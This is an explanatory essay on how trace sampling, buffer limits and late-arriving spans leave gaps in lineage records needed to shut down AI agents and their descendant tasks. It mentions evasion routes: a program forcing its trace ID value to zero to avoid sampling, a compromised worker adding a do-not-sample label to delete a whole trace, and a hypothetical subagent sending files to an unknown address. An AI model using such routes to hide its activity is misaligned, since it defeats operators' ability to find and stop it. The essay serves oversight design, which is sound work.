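# How Trace Sampling and Retention Limits Leave Gaps in Records of AI Task Lineage

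## Traces, spans and the record a shutdown needs

Distributed tracing follows one request through all the programs that help answer it. A click on a web shop's "buy" button may pass through dozens of programs on as many machines, and when it takes nine seconds instead of one, engineers want to know which program was slow. Each program therefore records what it did for the request, and a central database collects the records. *Trace Context* (2021), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) specification that many tracing tools share, describes tracing as a way to "follow, analyze and debug a transaction across multiple software components".

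AI agents produce the same kind of branching work. An agent preparing a market study can start other agents, called subagents, which start worker processes, which may schedule jobs for later. Each of these running or scheduled units of work is a task, and the tasks it starts, directly or through other tasks, are its descendants. To stop an agent and everything it set going, an operator needs a lineage record, which is a stored account of which task started which. The tracing system already holds similar information, but engineers built it for debugging, and it often keeps only part of the data, for a short time.

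Two events in 2026 have made this a practical matter. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would require the companies behind the largest AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. At the end of November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). On 14 October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) a public beta that lets developers send every agent turn, model call and tool use to their own tracing tools.

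### How a request becomes a trace

The basic record in tracing is the span, which describes one operation, from a database query to an agent's whole run. Each span holds its own ID, its parent span's ID, a start time and an end time. Spans that stem from one original request normally share a trace ID and together form a trace. The top span, called the root, has no parent.

Programs on different machines have to agree on these IDs, so each one attaches a short line of text, the traceparent header, to every request it sends. W3C fixed the format and gives this example:

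`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

| Part | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `00` | version | the edition of the format |
| `4bf9…4736` | trace ID | 16 bytes, the same for the whole trace |
| `00f0…02b7` | parent ID | 8 bytes, the ID of the caller's span |
| `01` | flags | 8 bits, of which the format uses one: the sampled flag |

A program that receives this header and records its work creates a new span ID, copies the trace ID, and stores the incoming parent ID as its parent. When it calls another program, it passes on the header with its own span ID as the parent ID.

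The header therefore identifies the immediate caller but no earlier ancestor. A program four levels below the root receives only the trace ID and its parent span's ID. A companion header, tracestate, carries vendors' own data, but W3C allows only one entry per vendor, which the vendor overwrites whenever the request returns to its system. Unless an operator arranges to pass more along, the chain from a task back to the original request exists only in the stored spans, each of which records one link.

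The sampled flag tells the next program whether the caller may have recorded trace data (01) or did not (00). W3C treats it as a recommendation to record or not, because a caller may be hostile or have a bug, and a busy service may have to record less than its caller did. A set flag therefore doesn't prove that a span exists. Programs must pass traceparent on whether or not the flag is set, so every task started by an unrecorded request still gets valid trace and parent IDs, but the trace store holds no span that contains them.

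### From the application to the trace store

A span goes through several steps before an engineer can search for it in a database. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, records a span for each model request and tool use, groups the spans into batches, and by default sends a batch every 5 seconds, according to Anthropic's documentation. The same program runs inside the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The batches typically go to a collector, a program that receives spans from many applications, processes them and passes them to the trace store, the database where a tracing system keeps the spans that reach it.

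The formats along this route come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common standards and software for tracing. Customers of OpenAI's Agents API can also download the traces of an agent's session in OpenTelemetry's format, once their organisation has switched on the export.

The agent does not wait for telemetry export to succeed. If the collector is unreachable or rejects the data, Claude Code drops the telemetry and by default shows the application no error, and the agent keeps working. Killing the process also destroys any telemetry still in the buffer. This is sensible for debugging, because a monitoring fault should not stop the work, but it is a problem for a shutdown. If an operator kills a worker two seconds after it schedules a job, the span for the scheduling may never have left the machine. In that case, the kill has destroyed the only trace data showing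 that the job exists.

### Reading a tree of tasks out of the spans

In this example, each request to a service starts one orchestrating agent, which divides the work among subagents. Day 0 is the day of the request.

| Task | Number | Started by |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrating agent | 1 | the request |
| Subagents | 4 | the orchestrating agent |
| Workers | 20 | the subagents, 5 each |
| Job scheduled for day 20 | 1 | one of the workers |
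| Total | 26 | |

Of the 26 tasks, 25 are descendants of the orchestrating agent. The service takes 1 million such requests a day, which creates 26 million tasks. One million of these are jobs scheduled to run 20 days later, so after the service's first 20 days, about 20 million jobs are waiting at any moment. The delay is meant to test the retention window, the time after which a trace store deletes its spans.

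Suppose an operator sees one subagent sending files to an unknown address and wants to stop it and everything it has started. The operator takes the trace ID from any of the subagent's spans and retrieves all spans that share it. Some of these have one of the subagent's spans as their parent, including the first spans of its 5 workers. The operator then repeats the search from the workers' spans, which may turn up the scheduling of the job. When a search finds nothing new, the operator has a tree with the subagent at the top, its 5 workers below it and perhaps a job below one of them.

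Real span trees have more branches than this because a single task produces many spans. Claude Code can write one for each agent turn, model call and tool use, and the operator has to group them into tasks. The method still fits agents well. In Anthropic's system, a subagent's spans nest under the span of the tool call that launched it, so the whole chain of delegation appears as one trace. The spans also carry a session ID by default. An operator needs a label like this, for a session, process or job, to get from a span to something that can be stopped.

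The method needs every link. If the spans of the worker that scheduled the job are missing, the job's span arrives with a parent ID that matches nothing in the store. Engineers call this an orphan span. Its trace ID still ties the job to the original request, which is enough to stop all 26 tasks. But an operator who wants to stop only one of the four subagents can't tell from the tree which one the job belongs to.

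### Two questions for the record

An operator who shuts down a task must be able to tell which of its descendants are alive and show afterwards that the shutdown missed none.

The operator needs to find out quickly which tasks are alive, because agents can keep starting new ones during the search. Waiting tasks count as alive, so the job for day 20 is included from the moment the worker schedules it. The operator needs to know that each descendant started and, if it has finished, that it ended. Trace data is poorly suited to this even when none is missing, because OpenTelemetry's standard libraries export a span only after its operation ends. While a worker runs, the trace store receives spans for its completed model calls, but the span covering the whole run arrives only after the run is over, so the store's records are most complete for tasks that no longer need stopping.

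Proving that nothing was missed is harder, because the operator must show that no other descendant is still running. A list of 25 stopped tasks is weak proof unless the operator can also give reason to believe there were only 25.

The bill before the U.S. Congress would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after certain serious incidents. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing. The company would have to preserve its telemetry and its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would check the confirmation by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". A company that failed to comply could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

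The bill does not define telemetry, so it is unclear whether the duty to preserve would extend to spans. The duty also begins only with the order, and a company cannot preserve what its tracing system discarded the week before. The bill does not mention subagents or tasks that an AI system starts. I think it doesn't need to when a company stops all inference, meaning all running of the model, since that stops every agent that depends on the model and requires no lineage record. But an order could also suspend only a single account or pattern of use, and then someone has to work out which tasks belong to it. A scheduled script that never calls the model would also keep running after inference stops. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left unclear what a kill switch shuts off, and for an agent with descendants the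 answer depends largely on lineage.

Tracing has a much more modest aim. OpenTelemetry's documentation page *Sampling* says that where most requests succeed at an acceptable speed, "you do not need 100% of your traces". A representative sample is enough, and for busy systems a sample of 1% or less commonly represents the rest very accurately. Head sampling selects traces when each request begins, or as early as possible.

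This is good advice for debugging. One percent of the example's traffic is 10,000 traces a day, enough to estimate how often workers fail or how long subagents take. But those traces contain nothing about the other 990,000 requests, and a shutdown usually concerns one particular request. Anthropic presents its trace export much as OpenTelemetry presents tracing. The uses Anthropic lists are debugging, improving agents with production data, and tracking usage, including flagging unusual activity, but not stopping a tree of tasks.

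OpenTelemetry suggests that operators may want to avoid sampling if regulation or something similar forbids them to drop data and they cannot send the unsampled part to cheap storage. A legal duty to prove that a shutdown was complete would plausibly put an operator in that position. But W3C notes in its specification that recording only some requests leads to broken traces, while recording all of them becomes "prohibitively expensive" under load.

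A record is shutdown-grade if it is complete enough for an operator to list every live descendant of a task and later show that none was missed. Whether trace data can meet that standard depends partly on how well programs report their work, and many now report it badly. In September 2026, OpenTelemetry was still asking, in *Help us stabilize environment variable context propagation* (2026), for reviewers of a shared way for a process to pass its trace context (the IDs and flag in the header) to the processes it starts. Without one, the spans of each process can end up in separate traces. Support can vary even within a single product. Claude Code picks up an incoming traceparent when it runs through the Agent SDK or as a one-off command, but ignores it in interactive sessions.

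From here on, we assume these faults have been repaired. Every program emits spans for everything it does and passes its trace context to everything it starts, including the job that runs on day 20. This assumption is generous to tracing, and it means that any gap left in the record comes from sampling, limits, delivery or deletion. Better instrumentation would not close such a gap.

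## Head sampling: deciding at the start which requests to record

Head sampling, which selects requests as they arrive, adds little overhead because programs can skip most of the work of tracing a request that nobody will record. In its usual form, it also keeps traces whole because every later program follows the first one's decision. Engineers value this because fragments of a trace are of little use to them. For a shutdown, it means that if the sampler dropped a request, the records of all its tasks are missing.

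### One decision for 26 tasks

OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specifies what the tracing library inside a program does when it creates a span. The library first looks for a trace ID in the incoming request and generates a random one if there is none. It then calls the sampler, a function that decides whether to keep or drop the span. The library generates a new span ID whatever the decision, because logs and error reports may refer to it. Finally, it creates the span. A dropped span holds only its IDs, and the library never exports it.

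The sampler receives only the trace ID, the parent's IDs and flag, the span's name and kind, and any labels or links that the program attached at the start. None of this shows that the request will lead to 25 further tasks, or that one of them will run 20 days later.

The usual configuration combines two samplers. A ratio sampler keeps a fixed share of traces, selected by trace ID. A parent-based sampler uses the ratio sampler only for root spans. For every other span, it follows the parent's decision, recording the span if the sampled flag is 01 and dropping it if the flag is 00. *Sampling Strategies*, from the open-source search and monitoring project OpenSearch, recommends a parent-based sampler for most deployments because it prevents some services from recording a trace that others drop.

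Suppose the example service uses this combination at 1%, and a request arrives whose trace ID falls in the other 99%. The first program drops the root span and passes on a header that ends in 00. The orchestrating agent's sampler reads the 00 and drops the agent's spans. The agent still sends each of its 4 subagents a header with valid IDs and the flag 00, and the subagents do the same for the 20 workers. One worker stores the header with the job it schedules. When the job starts on day 20, its sampler reads the same 00 and drops the job's spans too. The trace store has no record of any of the 26 tasks.

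An operator may still find the trace ID in an application log, but searching the trace store for it returns nothing. Of the roughly 20 million jobs waiting at any moment, about 19.8 million belong to requests with no trace in the store.

An operator can break the chain of copied decisions. The parent-based sampler has separate settings for parents in the same program and parents elsewhere, so a team can configure its agent service to record even when a remote caller did not. W3C allows this, since a program may change the flag whenever it writes a new parent ID. The agent's outgoing header then ends in 01, and everything below the agent is recorded too. The agent's top span has a parent that is missing from the store, but the tree beneath it is complete, and that tree is the part an operator needs to stop the agent. Any program in the chain may also change 01 to 00, and under the default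 settings every task below it then goes unrecorded.

### The threshold rule

A ratio sampler has to reject the same 99% of trace IDs on every machine without the machines consulting each other. The current rule, in OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, uses the trace ID itself as a lottery number. The last 56 bits of the ID, which are its last 14 hexadecimal digits, should be random. Call their value R. From the sampling probability p, the sampler computes a rejection threshold:

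T = (1 − p) × 2^56

The sampler records a trace when T ≤ R. The threshold T is how many of the 2^56 possible values of R the sampler rejects, so T is 0 for a sampler that records everything.

A program that keeps a trace passes its threshold on in the tracestate header, with trailing zeros removed. For 1% sampling, OpenTelemetry gives the example `ot=th:fd7`. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* explains how to decode fd7 by adding zeros until there are 14 digits, which gives fd700000000000, and reading the result as a hexadecimal number. Because the added digits are all zeros, the first three digits of R determine whether the sampler keeps the trace. Three hexadecimal digits can take 4,096 values, and fd7 is 4,055, so the sampler keeps traces with any of the 41 values from 4,055 to 4,095. That is 41 ÷ 4,096, or 1.001%, which is slightly over 1% because the threshold was shortened to three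 digits.

The trace ID in W3C's sample header ends in ce929d0e0e4736. A 1% sampler drops this trace because ce9 is smaller than fd7. The value lies 80.7% of the way through the range, so a service would have to record at least 19.3% of its traces to keep it. *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry*, by Elastic, a company that sells search and monitoring software, gives an example of a value that passes, fe123456789abc.

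Programs send the threshold only after a positive decision. A dropped request carries the flag 00 and no threshold, so a worker far down the tree cannot determine whether the service samples at 1% or 50%. A trace store can invert the probability and count each trace it receives as 4,096 ÷ 41, or about 100, requests. Elastic uses this to correct its traffic charts, which would otherwise show a hundredth of the real load. The store can therefore estimate quite well how many requests it is missing, but it cannot identify any of them.

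An operator who has a trace ID and knows the configured sampling rate can work out later whether the sampler dropped the trace, because the decision depends only on those two values. If the sampler should have kept the trace but a search finds nothing, that points to some other fault.

The same predictability is a weakness when the program that starts a request is under suspicion. OpenTelemetry lets that program set its own value of R in tracestate and forbids tracing libraries from overwriting it. This has ordinary uses, such as giving several related traces the same sampling decision. But a program could also set R to fourteen zeros, which is below every threshold except 0, to keep its requests out of any store whose samplers apply this rule at less than 100%.

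### Different rates in one trace

Teams often want different sampling rates for different services, because a busy service produces far more spans than a quiet one. In OpenTelemetry's example, a Frontend that handles valuable user requests records 100% of them, a Storage service records 10%, and a very busy Cache records 0.1%. Each of these services applies its own threshold instead of copying its caller's decision.

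All three services compare their thresholds with the same R, so any trace that passes the Cache's high threshold also passes the two lower ones. As a result, one trace in 1,000 is complete. If each service drew its own random number, only one in 10,000 would be. OpenTelemetry calls sampling consistent if, whenever one sampler keeps a trace, every sampler with an equal or higher probability keeps it too.

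The table applies the same rates to the tree of 26 tasks, with the orchestrating agent at 100%, subagents at 10%, and workers and jobs at 0.1%.

| Share of requests | Services with spans in the store | Agent tasks with spans in the store |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Frontend | 1 of 26 |
| 9.9% | Frontend and Storage | 5 of 26 |
| 0.1% | Frontend, Storage and Cache | 26 of 26 |

Over 1,000 requests, the store would hold spans from about 1,421 of 26,000 tasks, or 5.5%. Parent-based sampling at 1% would capture only 1% of tasks overall, but it would capture ten times as many of the tasks at the bottom, which are the most numerous and the hardest to find by other means. In nine requests out of ten, the operator would find an orchestrating agent with normal-looking spans and nothing beneath it. The agent's own spans might show that it launched four subagents, but not the workers or the job. An operator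 in a hurry could mistake this for a complete tree, which would be unlikely if the search returned nothing.

If workers instead recorded at a higher rate than the agents above them, the store would fill with orphan spans. Either way, the share of all trees stored complete cannot exceed the lowest sampling rate in the tree.

### What went wrong with the older ratio sampler

Consistency depends on every program treating the trace ID in the same way, and for years OpenTelemetry's programs had no agreed way to do it. The specification for the original ratio sampler, TraceIdRatioBased, required a deterministic calculation on the trace ID and required a sampler with a higher rate to keep everything that one with a lower rate would keep. But it did not specify which calculation to use. The working group could not agree on which bits of a trace ID it could trust to be random, and left the question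 as a "TODO" in version 1.0.

The omission did no harm at the root of a trace, where one program decides whether to record and the rest copy its decision. Below the root, it could leave traces incomplete. A subagent service in Python and a worker service in Java, both set to 10%, might each apply its own calculation and keep a different tenth of the traces. Some stored traces would then be missing the workers, and others the subagents. OpenTelemetry warns that even two versions of the library for the same language can give different results, and recommends this sampler only for root spans, inside a parent-based sampler.

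The sampler is easy to misconfigure. The setting `traceidratio` ignores the caller's sampling flag, while `parentbased_traceidratio` respects it. OpenSearch's guide offers both and describes `traceidratio` as "ensuring consistency across services", which OpenTelemetry's specification does not guarantee.

The fix required a change to W3C's Trace Context standard. A draft second version requires the last 56 bits of the trace ID to be random and adds a flag to mark IDs that meet this requirement. OpenTelemetry has deprecated the old sampler in favour of ProbabilitySampler, which applies the threshold rule, though the specification still lists the new sampler as in development. Elastic reports that developers have added threshold sampling to the Java, JavaScript and Python libraries.

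The old sampler will stay in use for some time because OpenTelemetry forbids library maintainers from removing it or changing its behaviour before 1 January 2027. After that, it encourages them to replace the old sampler silently with the new one. Organisations rarely upgrade every program at once, so many systems will run old and new calculations side by side. OpenTelemetry advises keeping ratio sampling at the root until every program has upgraded.

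### How much systems record

Head sampling at very low rates goes back to Google's tracing system, described in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010). Its first production version recorded on average one trace in 1,024. In Google's tests on a web search cluster, tracing every request raised average latency by 16.3%, while tracing one in 16 raised it by 2.1%, which was within the experimental error. Some high-traffic services sampled as few as 0.01% of requests. Google also discarded more whole traces at collection to limit the size of its repositories, so a trace could pass the first sampler and still never be stored.

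Sigelman and colleagues defended such rates by arguing that in a high-volume service, any pattern worth noticing will turn up thousands of times. This is convincing for a slow database query but not for a shutdown, which concerns one particular set of tasks. They also recognised that a low rate can miss important events in quieter services, and judged that a service with dozens of requests a second could handle the load of tracing them all.

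Jaeger, an open-source tracing system, adopted a similarly low default. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives that default as 0.1% and reports that some production systems recorded as little as 0.001% of requests. At 0.001%, the example service would record 10 of its million daily requests.

OpenTelemetry's libraries now default to a parent-based sampler that records every root span, and Elastic's versions for Java, Node.js and Python also sample 100% by default. In a new installation, therefore, head sampling leaves gaps only if somebody has configured it to.

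The person who chose a service's sampling rate may work on a different team. OpenTelemetry's *Manage Telemetry with SDK*, the guide for Java, notes that the default records 100% of spans "unless a calling application performs sampling". If the web gateway in front of an agent service samples at 1%, the agent service records 1% of its runs, even though its own rate is still set to 100%. A default can also come from the tracing system. According to the documentation for version 2.20, released in July 2026, Jaeger leaves ordinary head sampling to OpenTelemetry's libraries but can send them sampling rates remotely. If an operator uses that feature without providing any rates, Jaeger returns 0.1% for every service.

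Published advice bases the sampling rate on traffic. OpenSearch recommends recording everything below 100 requests per second, 10% between 100 and 1,000, and 5% above that, followed by a second selection in the collector. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling from about 1,000 traces per second. *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability*, from the open-source machine learning platform MLflow, puts that threshold at a few hundred.

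One million requests a day is only about 12 per second, so by all three rules the example service should record everything. But the rules count requests, and an agent's request produces much more trace data than a web page's. tianpan.co's *Your Agent Traces Are Lying* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, estimates that agents produce 10 to 50 times as many spans as traditional services, and that each span is larger. At that ratio, the example service generates as many spans as a web service handling roughly 120 to 600 requests per second, a range where OpenSearch recommends recording only 10%. A team trying to limit its tracing bill could easily end up sampling.

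### Whether to sample agents

Teams may also end up with a low rate by carrying over the setting they use for web traffic. In Sentry's *Sample AI traces at 100% without sampling everything*, a developer at the monitoring company recalls building a site where an agent suggested ways to speed up web pages. The developer recorded every trace during development but only 10% in production, because that was the instrumentation's recommended rate.

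Sentry now advises recording every agent run. Its *Sampling Strategies* explains that if the sampler drops the root span, every model call, tool use and handoff to another agent beneath it is lost. Agents usually run inside the handling of a web request, so the root span belongs to that request and the sampler decides before the agent has started. Sentry therefore recommends listing the web routes that lead to agents, such as an address containing "/api/agent", and recording those at 100%. For other requests, its sample code follows the caller's decision, or records 20% if there is no caller. The code checks the route first, so it records agent requests even when the caller has dropped the trace.

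Such a list covers only the routes that somebody thought of. If a customer-support page normally answers from a database but hands one question in 50 to an agent, the tracing system can't tell at the start of a request whether it will go to the agent. The team has to record all 50 requests or accept that some agents will run unrecorded.

Like Sentry, MLflow advises against sampling agent calls. The same prompt rarely produces the same output twice, so a dropped trace may have been the only evidence of why an agent acted as it did. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, recommends keeping all telemetry from generative AI and sampling the rest. It argues that the volume is limited because every generative AI span corresponds to a model call the customer has paid for. Sentry likewise says that the model calls in an agent run cost far more than the trace data. Both companies sell the storage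 they recommend, but their cost argument is plausible for spans of model calls. It applies less to worker processes and scheduled scripts that never call a model but still belong in a lineage record.

The main disagreement is about routine runs. tianpan.co's *Agent Trace Sampling* (2026) recommends head sampling successful runs at 1–10%, which is enough to measure traffic and success rates, and calls the resulting loss "statistical, not categorical". The earlier post on the same blog calls head sampling "actively destructive" for agents, but it recommends keeping every call from some runs and none from the rest. Neither approach is adequate for shutting down a particular agent. Head sampling happens before anyone can tell which runs will be routine, and if that agent's run was not sampled, the operator has no trace of it.

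For teams that can't afford to record every request, Sentry suggests writing a short log entry for every model call, whether or not the request is sampled. Its sample entry records the model's name, the token counts, the time taken and whether the call succeeded. An operator could see from this that an unsampled agent had been running, but the entry has no field for the task that made the call or for that task's parent.

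## Tail sampling: deciding after a wait which requests to keep

A tail sampler waits until most of a request's work is done before deciding whether to keep its trace. Every program records all its spans and sends them to a collector, which holds them for a time and then keeps or deletes the whole trace. The collector can therefore keep the trace of every request that failed or ran slowly, which no head sampler can do. OpenTelemetry considers tail sampling almost always necessary for larger systems that have to sample. But the programs have to do the full work of tracing every request, which Zhang and colleagues designed their Hindsight system to avoid.

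Tail sampling seems better suited to a shutdown, because the agent an operator wants to stop may well have produced an error or an unusually long run. But a collector can test only the spans it has received by the time it decides, and an agent's descendants may keep working for hours or days after that.

### Thirty seconds and a list of rules

OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) describes the component of the OpenTelemetry collector that does tail sampling. When the first span of a trace arrives, the processor opens an entry in memory under the trace ID and adds later spans with that ID to it. After a wait, it tests the collected spans against a list of policies and either forwards them all towards the trace store or deletes them. The default wait is 30 seconds from the arrival of the first span, according to Grafana Labs' *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling*, the manual for a product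 that contains the same processor.

The operator writes the policies. These are the main types:

| Policy | Keeps a trace when | Effect on a quick task without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Status code | a span reports an error | no match |
| Latency | the time from the earliest start to the latest end exceeds a limit | no match |
| Attribute | a span carries a certain label or value | match only if somebody wrote a rule for the label |
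| Probabilistic | the trace ID falls within a set percentage | match by chance |
| Drop | never: it deletes traces that meet its conditions | deletion if the conditions fit |

The processor deletes a trace if any drop policy matches it, regardless of the other policies. Otherwise, it keeps the trace if at least one other policy matches and deletes it if none do.

The subagent in the earlier example was sending files to an unknown address. If every transfer succeeds at normal speed, its spans show no errors or delays, and the processor treats them like spans from a healthy run. An attribute policy could catch the unknown address, but only if someone had thought to check for it beforehand.

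Tail sampling is meant to discard healthy runs. Datadog, a monitoring company, gives an example configuration that cuts the volume of exported traces by about 98% while its traffic charts still cover every request. A lineage record built from those traces would be missing most of its trees. Elastic's list of causes of missing traces includes default rules that leave out long-running requests and transactions without errors. A worker that runs for two hours without an error fits both descriptions.

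A program could also use drop policies to hide its activity. OpenTelemetry's sample configuration deletes any trace with a span labelled `app.do_not_sample`, even if another policy would keep it. Under that rule, a compromised worker could delete the record of all 26 tasks by adding the label to one of its own spans, provided the span arrived before the sampling decision.

### Why one collector must receive the whole trace

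A busy service needs several collectors. OpenTelemetry's *Scaling the Collector* warns against simply adding more of them behind a load balancer, because each would base its sampling decisions only on the spans it received, and decisions about the same trace could differ.

Suppose three collectors split the spans at random, and one worker in the tree of 26 tasks reports an error. The collector that receives the worker's span keeps its share of the trace. The other two have only healthy spans, so they delete their shares. The store ends up with about nine of the 26 tasks.

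The usual remedy, which OpenTelemetry's *Gateway deployment pattern* describes, is to put a layer of collectors that do no sampling in front of the ones that do. Each collector in the front layer uses the trace ID to calculate which sampling collector should receive a span. Since they all use the same calculation, every span of a trace goes to the same sampling collector.

This works as long as the list of sampling collectors stays the same. When the list changes, about one in N trace IDs moves to a different collector, where N is the number of collectors, according to OpenTelemetry's *Trace ID/Service-name aware load-balancing exporter* (2025). The front collectors also refresh their lists at different times, so for a few seconds two of them may send parts of one trace to different sampling collectors.

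Adding or removing a collector rarely affects a web request that lasts one second. But the example service always has about 20 million jobs waiting, and each job's span arrives up to 20 days after the rest of its trace. If the operator adds or removes a collector in a group of ten, the spans of about 2 million of those jobs will go to a collector that has never handled their trace. OpenTelemetry suggests grouping each trace before sending it on in one piece, but this only moves the wait to an earlier point.

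### What the buffer can hold

The processor holds at most 50,000 traces by default. When the buffer is full and a new trace arrives, the processor removes the oldest one, even if its 30 seconds have not passed. This sets a limit on traffic:

50,000 traces ÷ 30 seconds ≈ 1,667 new traces per second

At a steady 2,000 traces per second, each trace leaves the buffer after 25 seconds, five seconds before its decision is due. Only a sixth of the traffic is above the limit, but the buffer evicts every trace in turn, so under the default settings a service that stays at this rate would lose almost all of them. OpenTelemetry's sample configuration leaves no margin, with room for 100 traces, a 10-second wait and an expected 10 new traces per second.

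The real limit can be lower. OpenTelemetry warns that if a round of decisions takes longer than a second, later decisions may come later than planned. Datadog (2026) describes an August 2026 change that lets operators split the processor's work into parallel parts, because at high traffic, taking in spans could leave too little time for decisions.

At about 12 requests per second, the example service is far below the limit on an ordinary day, but a burst could exceed it. If a customer starts 50,000 agent runs within 30 seconds, the new traces push out every undecided trace already in the buffer, including those of unrelated customers. The processor counts the traces it evicted too early but does not record which ones they were.

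An operator can set the processor to make new traces wait for space instead of evicting those already in the buffer. The new spans then pile up in the queues in front of the collector, which also have limits.

The processor also has an optional maximum trace size, which is off by default. If an operator sets one, the processor immediately deletes any trace that grows past it, without applying the policies. This protects the collector's memory, but it can delete the trace of an agent that starts thousands of workers. Refinery, Honeycomb's tail sampler, has a milder rule. According to Honeycomb, a trace with more than 32,000 spans becomes eligible for an early decision, so its remaining spans arrive after that decision.

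OpenTelemetry is working on a similar change for full buffers. Its *Adaptive Tail Sampling Processor* describes a newer component, still in alpha, that decides whether to keep a trace when a full buffer evicts it, instead of dropping it without a decision. The component can use only the spans that have arrived by then.

### Spans that arrive after the decision

A late span is one that reaches the collector after the decision on its trace. OpenTelemetry distinguishes three cases, depending on what the processor still holds:

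- If the decision is still in the buffer, the late span follows it. Nothing in the late span can change it.
- If the decision has left the buffer, the processor treats the span as the start of a new trace, waits another 30 seconds and decides again on the late spans alone.
- If the operator has switched on a decision cache, the processor looks up the earlier decision there. The cache stores only trace IDs, so it can cover a much longer period than the buffer.

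To apply these cases to the example tree, suppose the orchestrating agent and its 4 subagents hand out the work and finish within 20 seconds. The 20 workers continue in the background and finish together two hours after the request. The job runs for 10 seconds on day 20. Each task produces one span, which reaches the collector when the task ends. The operator's policies keep traces with an error, traces longer than one minute, and 10% of all traces, chosen by trace ID.

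The 10% that the probabilistic policy selects are always kept whole because the policy produces the same result each time. What happens to the other 90% depends on how long the sampler keeps its decision.

The default buffer holds 50,000 entries. Every request opens an entry three times, once for the agents, once for the workers and once for the job. After the service has been running for 20 days, that makes 3 million entries a day, so the buffer covers only 24 minutes. By the time the workers finish, the decision has been out of the buffer for more than an hour and a half.

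The processor therefore decides again, this time on 20 spans, and keeps them because each lasted two hours, well over the one-minute limit. It has already deleted the spans of the agents that started them, because that part of the trace was quick and had no errors. On day 20 it deletes the job's span for the same reason. The store now holds the middle of the tree without its top or bottom. All 20 worker spans are orphans. Their parent IDs still divide them into four groups of five, but the store has no record of the four subagents those IDs belong to.

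With the buffer raised to 200,000 entries, it covers about 2.4 hours. The workers' spans then arrive while the decision is still there, so they no longer open new entries. The decision to delete applies to them too, and the store holds nothing from the request. This would be true even if a worker had failed in its second hour, because the error would arrive after the decision.

The table compares these results with those for a request in which a subagent hits an error during the first 20 seconds. It leaves out the 10% that are kept in full.

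| When the late spans arrive | Tasks in the store, no errors | Tasks in the store, subagent error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision gone for workers and job (default) | 20 of 26, workers only | 25 of 26, no job |
| Decision in the buffer for workers, gone for the job | 0 of 26 | 25 of 26, no job |
| Decision cached for 20 days | 0 of 26 | 26 of 26 |

For an operator, 25 of 26 may be the worst result in the table. The tree has a root and every stored span has its parent, so there are no orphans to indicate a gap. If the operator investigates after the job has run, the missing task is the one that was still running long after the others had finished.

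Most real workers also send a span for each model call as it ends. Over two hours, the processor would make several separate decisions about these spans, and it could delete most of a worker's model-call spans but keep the long span that closes the run.

OpenTelemetry has a metric for how late spans were when the processor deleted them because an earlier decision was still in the buffer. The metric does not cover the default result above, where the processor has no earlier decision and counts the workers' spans as a new trace, so an operator watching it would see no sign of the split.

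### Operating a tail sampler

OpenTelemetry describes tail sampling as hard to set up and run. The rules can grow large and have to change along with the systems they cover. The sampler has to accept and store a lot of data, which can take dozens or even hundreds of machines, depending on traffic. When it cannot keep up, it may need to fall back to methods that use less computation. Some operators also apply head sampling to very busy services to protect the tail sampler from overload.

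One such fallback is Stress Relief, an emergency mode in Honeycomb's Refinery. It is off by default, but Honeycomb recommends turning it on. Refinery scores its own load from 0 to 100. At 90, it stops applying the operator's rules to new traces and keeps one in 100, chosen by trace ID alone, until the score falls below 75. Honeycomb advises keeping fewer traces in this mode than under the normal rules, such as one in 30 or fewer for a service that normally keeps one in 10.

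While Stress Relief is active, it overrides any rule that keeps every agent run. A team that follows Honeycomb's advice to keep all telemetry from generative AI would therefore still lose the traces of 99% of new agent runs at the default rate. A sudden surge of agent activity could trigger this emergency mode, and such a surge is also a likely reason for wanting to stop the agents.

Long-running work adds to the load even when traffic is steady. Honeycomb's *Diagnose Refinery Performance Through Trace Patterns* lists background jobs, retries and workflows with several asynchronous stages as common causes of traces that stay open and fill the memory. It recommends capping the wait and, where possible, splitting long workflows into separate traces at the points where one stage hands over to the next. This helps the sampler, but shutting the work down requires a record of those handovers. If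 the job for day 20 starts its own trace, it does not share a trace ID with the worker that scheduled it.

Elastic's *Tail-based sampling* explains that the company's server decides whether to keep a trace when its root span ends, and stores the spans on disk until then, for up to 30 minutes by default. If an orchestrating agent keeps the root span open for two hours while it waits for its workers, the server deletes every span that arrived in the first 90 minutes. If the root span never arrives, the server deletes the whole trace. Its counter for dropped data does not include spans that it stored and never passed on.

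A full disk does less harm to a lineage record, because by default the server stops sampling and passes everything on, though this can overload the database behind it. Operators who want to protect the database can have the server discard the data instead, but Elastic warns that this can leave broken traces.

### Longer waits and bigger caches

An operator who knows that workers run for two hours can raise the default wait to a little over two hours and enlarge the buffer to match. In a test by Elastic, a collector with a five-minute wait used about 700 MiB of working memory for roughly 29,000 traces of five spans each, or about 5 kilobytes per span. At that size and with one span per task, a two-hour wait would take two or three gigabytes for the example service. Real agents produce more and larger spans, but a large machine could still hold them.

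Waiting for the job to finish is harder because the collector would have to hold 25 spans for each of 20 million requests, or about 2.5 terabytes in memory. Elastic has contributed a way to keep the waiting spans on disk, where that much space is cheap. In a test with a wait of only five minutes, disk storage and a setting that checks spans as they arrive together cut peak working memory by 65% but nearly doubled processor time. OpenTelemetry still classes the disk storage as alpha.

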